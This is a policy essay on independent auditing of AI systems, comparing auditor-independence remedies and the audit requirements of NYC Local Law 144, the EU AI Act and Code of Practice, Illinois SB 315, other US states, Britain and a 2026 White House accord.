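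TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to make changes first. The effect of those failures on the seal's reliability depends on which sites failed. In the example above, 12 per cent of applicants would be about 13 sites. If all 13 were dishonest, the seal would become a good sign, but if the certifier rejected honest and dishonest sites at the same rate, it would remain a bad one.

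A better objection to the study is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe had never promised. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Both points can be true, and the same gap exists between what ISO/IEC 42001 covers and what a hospital wants to know about an assistant.

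Adverse selection is probably a smaller problem for ISO/IEC 42001 than it was for TRUSTe, because certifiers have to send auditors and return every year. But the risk may grow as more companies apply. By Edelman's measure, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. The early members' good reputations may have made the seal more attractive to worse companies. Researchers could look for the same trend in AI by running identical security tests on products from certified and uncertified suppliers.

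### Ways to make auditors more independent

Random assignment stops companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It worked in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were active in the first year and took similar measurements at every plant. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, a random draw would often pick the same one again, and each new firm might need months to learn the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues propose a milder measure, standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for companies to pick a favourable auditor.

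They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A levy on all developers could supply a central fund like the one researchers raised for the trial in Gujarat. METR already refuses payment for its assessments, but it still needs the companies to grant it access. Independent funding would therefore do little to make auditors independent unless someone other than the company also controlled access.

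Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest from an auditor's past and future jobs. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a person who has advised a company on its management system should normally wait two years before auditing it. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods both before and after an audit, so that an auditor also could not join a company soon after auditing it. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant had a similar purpose, but false reports were still common.

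A second team can check an auditor's work by repeating only a sample of the results. If the auditor has falsified one result in ten and the team repeats 20 at random, it has an 88 per cent chance of repeating at least one false result. For AI, the first auditor would have to preserve the prompts, settings and model version, or the second team could mistake an honest difference for fraud.

Liability would make careless certification expensive for the certifier. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site, and it told visitors in its terms not to rely on its seal. Edelman suggested holding certifiers liable for the worst errors if they had not taken reasonable care. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or equivalent cover for failures in certifying the management system, but not for harm caused by the client's product. Too much liability could drive auditors out of the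 market or make them write conclusions too cautious to be useful. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

A public body could inspect the auditors themselves. In 2002, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with standards approved by the government and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Accreditation bodies already check certifiers, but certifiers usually pay them for it, so accreditation bodies can have the same conflict of interest as the certifiers they check. After the 2002 reform, companies still paid their own auditors. Three former heads of the American securities regulator had supported making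 companies change auditors regularly, but the reform did not require it.

Of these remedies, repeat checks look the easiest to introduce, because they leave existing contracts in place. Judging by the Gujarat researchers' argument, these checks would work best if companies could also no longer choose their auditor. Any scheme could still be too narrow or favour the wrong people. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

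### Too few qualified auditors

Strict independence is hard to require when few people can do the work. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, advised those companies or hope to join one. A two-year wait matters more in AI than in accounting, because an engineer who left a developer in December 2024 has never worked on the models it sells today. If the rules exclude everyone with a connection, the remaining auditors may not know enough to notice what a company has left out.

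The entry requirements in ISO/IEC 42006 suggest that experience is scarce. An auditor needs a university-level education, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least 24 hours of audit training, but only one year of work related to AI. The leader of an audit team should have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, three information security audits under ISO/IEC 27001 will do instead. Until then, a person may lead an AI audit without having taken part in one. Any new standard has this problem at first, since nobody has experience of auditing against it.

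Other evidence of a shortage comes from people with an interest in the market. In techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, Synoptix, which sells assurance services, lists missing expertise and technical skills among the obstacles. Brundage and colleagues call for the number of auditors to grow rapidly without a loss of quality. Neither source gives the number of qualified auditors or the number the industry needs.

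Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations that lack expertise form consortia or hire subcontractors. A specialist in biological weapons could test one part of a model while a security firm examined the company's networks. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from outsourcing ISO/IEC 42001 audits to other organisations, but lets them engage individual outside auditors and technical experts. The experts may advise the audit team but not act as auditors, and an auditor must accompany them. A certifier can therefore bring in knowledge that its own auditors lack, as long as the auditor in charge knows enough to recognise bad advice. But the rules bar anyone with a conflict of interest, whether employee or outsider, so many of the specialists who know a developer's models best may be unavailable.

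## What laws and voluntary commitments require of audits

The rules for certifiers matter only once a company has agreed to an audit. A few laws require some companies to accept an outside check, and in September 2026 six large AI companies promised the US government they would hire external auditors. The main regimes differ in what the outside reviewer examines and what happens after a bad result.

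| | New York City, Local Law 144 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU Code of Practice | Illinois, SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2023 | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | Audits from January 2028 | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |
| What someone checks | Selection rates of a hiring tool, by sex and race | The system and how its supplier manages quality | A general-purpose model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards | The developer's compliance with the Act, including its own safety framework | The developer's internal controls |
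| Standard | A formula with no pass mark | The Act's requirements | The developer's own limits on acceptable risk | The Act and the developer's framework | None named |
| Who checks | An independent auditor | The supplier, or for some systems an approved outside body | Qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions | An independent third party | An external auditor or evaluator |
| Access | Selection records | Documents and data, and the model if necessary | The model, for an adequate time | The Act contains access requirements | Not specified |
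| Who sees the result | The public, in summary | Mainly public authorities | The European Commission's AI Office | Two state authorities, and the public in redacted form | A committee of the board |
| After a bad result | The employer may go on using the tool | The supplier may not sell the system | The developer must reconsider the risk | The state can sue | The company is to fix the problem |

### New York City's hiring law

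Local Law 144 has the longest record. It covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants and substantially assists or replaces a human decision. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

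The auditor needs only the records of who was selected, not the software. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40 of 200 men (20 per cent) and 27 of 180 women (15 per cent), the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

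The law does not require a margin of error either. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in five with samples of this size. Applicants who read the summary may therefore see discrimination where there is none, or overlook it where a small group's ratio looks good by chance.

The audit tests a very narrow claim and gives no evidence on whether the tool selects people who would be good at the job. A tool that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample, although it would be useless to the employer. A tool that rejected everyone over 55 could also have ratios close to 1, because the auditor does not have to measure age or disability.

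*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use an automated hiring tool and others may have decided that theirs does not "substantially assist" a decision. Employers make that judgement themselves and need not publish it, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law.

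The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department relied on complaints and had received only two about these tools, as people seldom complain about software they don't know exists. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Employers face a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so the penalties could add up if violations are detected.

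### Self-assessment and notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has much broader requirements for what it calls high-risk systems. Suppliers must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For many of these systems, though, no outsider has to check that the supplier has met these requirements.

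The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including recruitment, education and access to essential services, suppliers assess their own systems and sign a declaration that the systems conform. In the eighth, biometrics such as face recognition, suppliers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant European standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to assess products. The same recruitment tool could therefore need an outside audit of one ratio in New York but no outside audit in Paris.

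The rules are stricter for AI in products that already need an outside check. The X-ray sorter would count as a medical device in the EU, so a notified body would have to approve it before the supplier could sell it there. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, that body also examines whether the device meets the AI requirements. It has full access to the training and test data, may demand further tests and can run its own if the supplier's are inadequate. If other reasonable means of checking have failed, it can ask for the model itself, including its parameters. In AI auditing terms, the body can then move from outside-the-box to white-box access.

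A supplier that cannot get the necessary certificate may not sell the system in the EU, and one that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These are the strongest consequences in any of these regimes. Suppliers enter most systems in the listed areas in a public EU database, but they keep the detailed technical documentation for the authorities, so the public sees little of the underlying evidence.

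The notified body also needs criteria to measure against, because the requirement for "appropriate" accuracy doesn't set a number. Harmonised standards are supposed to make the requirements more specific. A supplier that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, once the European Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission had asked the European committees CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. A draft on quality management reached public consultation in October 2025, and the committees were then aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

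The delay is the main reason the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments agreed in 2026, moves the start date for the listed areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The new standards may still let suppliers set their own thresholds, as ISO/IEC 25059 does. A notified body would then have to judge, with little guidance, whether the X-ray supplier's 2 per cent limit on missed films was reasonable.

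### Outside evaluators in the EU's Code of Practice

Different rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate the models and reduce the risks. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

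Appendix 3.5 of that chapter, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These evaluators test the model, for example for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, but do not audit whether the company followed its procedures.

The appendix excuses a developer from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or at least as safe as, one already shown to be safe. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a good deal because there are so few qualified evaluators. It is hard to object to in principle,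 since a clean result from an unqualified evaluator would be weak evidence of safety.

The access terms are better than those most outside testers have had. After release, developers are to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards, which helps close the elicitation gap.

The evaluators' findings go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the public gets at most a summary. The developer sets its own risk tiers in advance and says which are acceptable, so if an evaluator finds that a model gives substantial help with a cyberattack, the developer could answer that this falls below its limit. The AI Office can challenge that answer, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act.

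### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to make the largest AI developers hire an auditor. The governor signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually called SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the audit duty covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets these conditions, whichever is later.

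The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it recognises and reduces these risks, and must follow it.

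The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for doing so. The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

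The Illinois Act requires the auditor to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by DWT, another law firm, adds that the Act has detailed requirements on competence and on screening for conflicts of interest. The developer still chooses the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The Act also sets requirements for access, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*.

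The standard for the audit itself is the weakest part. Levi and colleagues report that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Accountants have such standards, but AI auditors still had none when Krywko examined the issue. Unless they have them by 2028, the first auditors will largely have to decide for themselves how many test records to reread or how many engineers to interview.

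A critical report gives the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit but does not automatically lead to a penalty. A lawsuit can cost the developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These are small sums for a company with at least $500 million in revenue, so publicity may worry developers more. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty starts. That would help them find problems early, although nothing obliges them to publish the results.

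### Why California and New York stop short of audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are much like the Illinois law. They require large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before release and tell the state about serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither requires an independent audit. Before releasing a model, a California developer must disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess its risks, but it can comply by disclosing that none did.

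In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits from 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53, the law the state adopted instead. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design and disclose their own practices and gives government bodies the power to verify what they disclose. This is a reasonable way to begin, because companies hold most of the expertise. But state agencies need staff who can understand the evidence, and disclosure alone gives those staff only what the company chose to write down. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts self-reported compliance in California, New York and parts of the EU AI Act with independent verification in Illinois.

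Some states have started with the auditors instead of the developers. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supplied experts to lawmakers, describes two California laws of 2026. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for organisations that verify AI, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license auditors. California will therefore have registered auditors, but its largest AI developers will have no duty to hire them. This order may still make sense, because requiring developers to hire auditors before anyone has defined a competent one encourages cheap audits.

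Federal policy could override all of these laws, since the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers. The three states already let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. DWT points out that only Illinois requires the federal standard to mandate third-party audits at least as rigorous as those in the Illinois law.

### Keeping a promise and being safe

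Under SB 315, an auditor mainly checks whether a developer kept its own commitments. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that a person will review every alarm from its monitoring of internal AI agents within a day, but people review only 90 per cent of them in time. A second developer promises to review one alarm in ten within a week, and does. The auditor would have to report a deviation at the first developer and none at the second, although the first is probably safer. A developer that expects an audit therefore has a reason to promise less.

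The Act limits this somewhat. A framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous and the protection of its weights. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so critics can see when a promise is weakened. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith. An auditor who found private test results that contradicted a public claim of low risk would have something to report even if the company had followed every procedure. But the Act does not set the thresholds, so a developer could comply with a framework whose thresholds most experts considered reckless.

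One practical argument for checking whether companies keep their promises is that this is much easier than determining whether a model is safe. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and finds little agreement about which risks are most important. An auditor can establish with some confidence whether a safety team approved a model before its release. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether the model is safe, and a court might hesitate to fine a company over that question.

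Outside evaluators under the EU Code come closer to assessing safety because they test what a model can do, although the developer sets the limit on acceptable risk. A notified body goes further because the law sets the requirements and the body can refuse a certificate, but its method suits an X-ray sorter much better than a general-purpose model. For frontier developers, the best available option is probably to combine an Illinois audit of the developer's promises with evaluators who test the model and are free to criticise those promises, as METR did when it questioned the evidence in Anthropic's risk report.

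### Britain's plan for an assurance market

Britain has no general duty to have AI systems audited. In its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, the government instead aims to improve the supply of auditors. It plans a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information assessors need. It also plans an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The government considered accrediting assurance firms but judged that it was too early because the standards they would work to were still immature. A British hospital that wants its record-summarising assistant audited will therefore have to write the audit into the contract.

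### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks. Companies should:

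1. have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
2. have an internal team confirm that these controls work and that someone repairs the problems they reveal;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are working;
4. have an independent committee of the board receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company deals with the problems.

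Banks and other large companies divide up their checks in a similar way. The arrangement helps because an auditor who reports to independent directors is harder for a product manager to ignore. At the third layer, however, the auditor is again checking whether the company's own controls work, and would have little to examine at a company with few controls.

Officials and reporters have described the auditor's task inconsistently. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the agreement has auditors assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended. A White House statement of 3 December, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". Auditing controls, auditing systems and monitoring safety would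 be three different jobs. An auditor of controls might check that a monitoring program raises an alarm when an agent tries to reach the internet. An auditor of systems would test the agents themselves. An auditor who monitored safety from day to day would be doing part of the company's own work, and could hardly give an independent opinion of it.

The accord does not name an audit standard or state that the auditor has a right of access. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to publish it. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they may end up writing the criteria for their own audits. The accord creates no legal duty now, though it leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. A company would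 be expected to fix the problems in a damning report, but if it did not, customers and regulators might never find out. An accord like this could not meet Illinois's condition for a federal standard, because it does not make audits mandatory.

The original text had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the six companies, with SpaceX in xAI's place, agreed with the administration's AI task force in December:

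| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

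The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring them is a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts in early January may have nothing fixed to audit against. The board committee may hold its first review without an auditor's report, because even a moderate AAL-2 audit takes months and a thorough one could not be ready by the end of January. The early deadlines are still useful because, by New Year's Day, anyone can ask the six companies whom they hired and for what, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

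Before these dates were set, Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, objected that the accord does not specify who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work.

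The criticism is correct, even though Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would probably gain business if companies had to use accredited firms. Schellman also certified the AI management system of Anthropic, one of the signatories. Anthropic's position illustrates the problem. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic might cite METR, whose staff study what Anthropic's models do inside the company, or a firm such as Schellman, which examines its management procedures. METR accepts no payment, so it may not count as "hired". A customer told only that Anthropic had an external auditor would not know which kind of examination had taken place.
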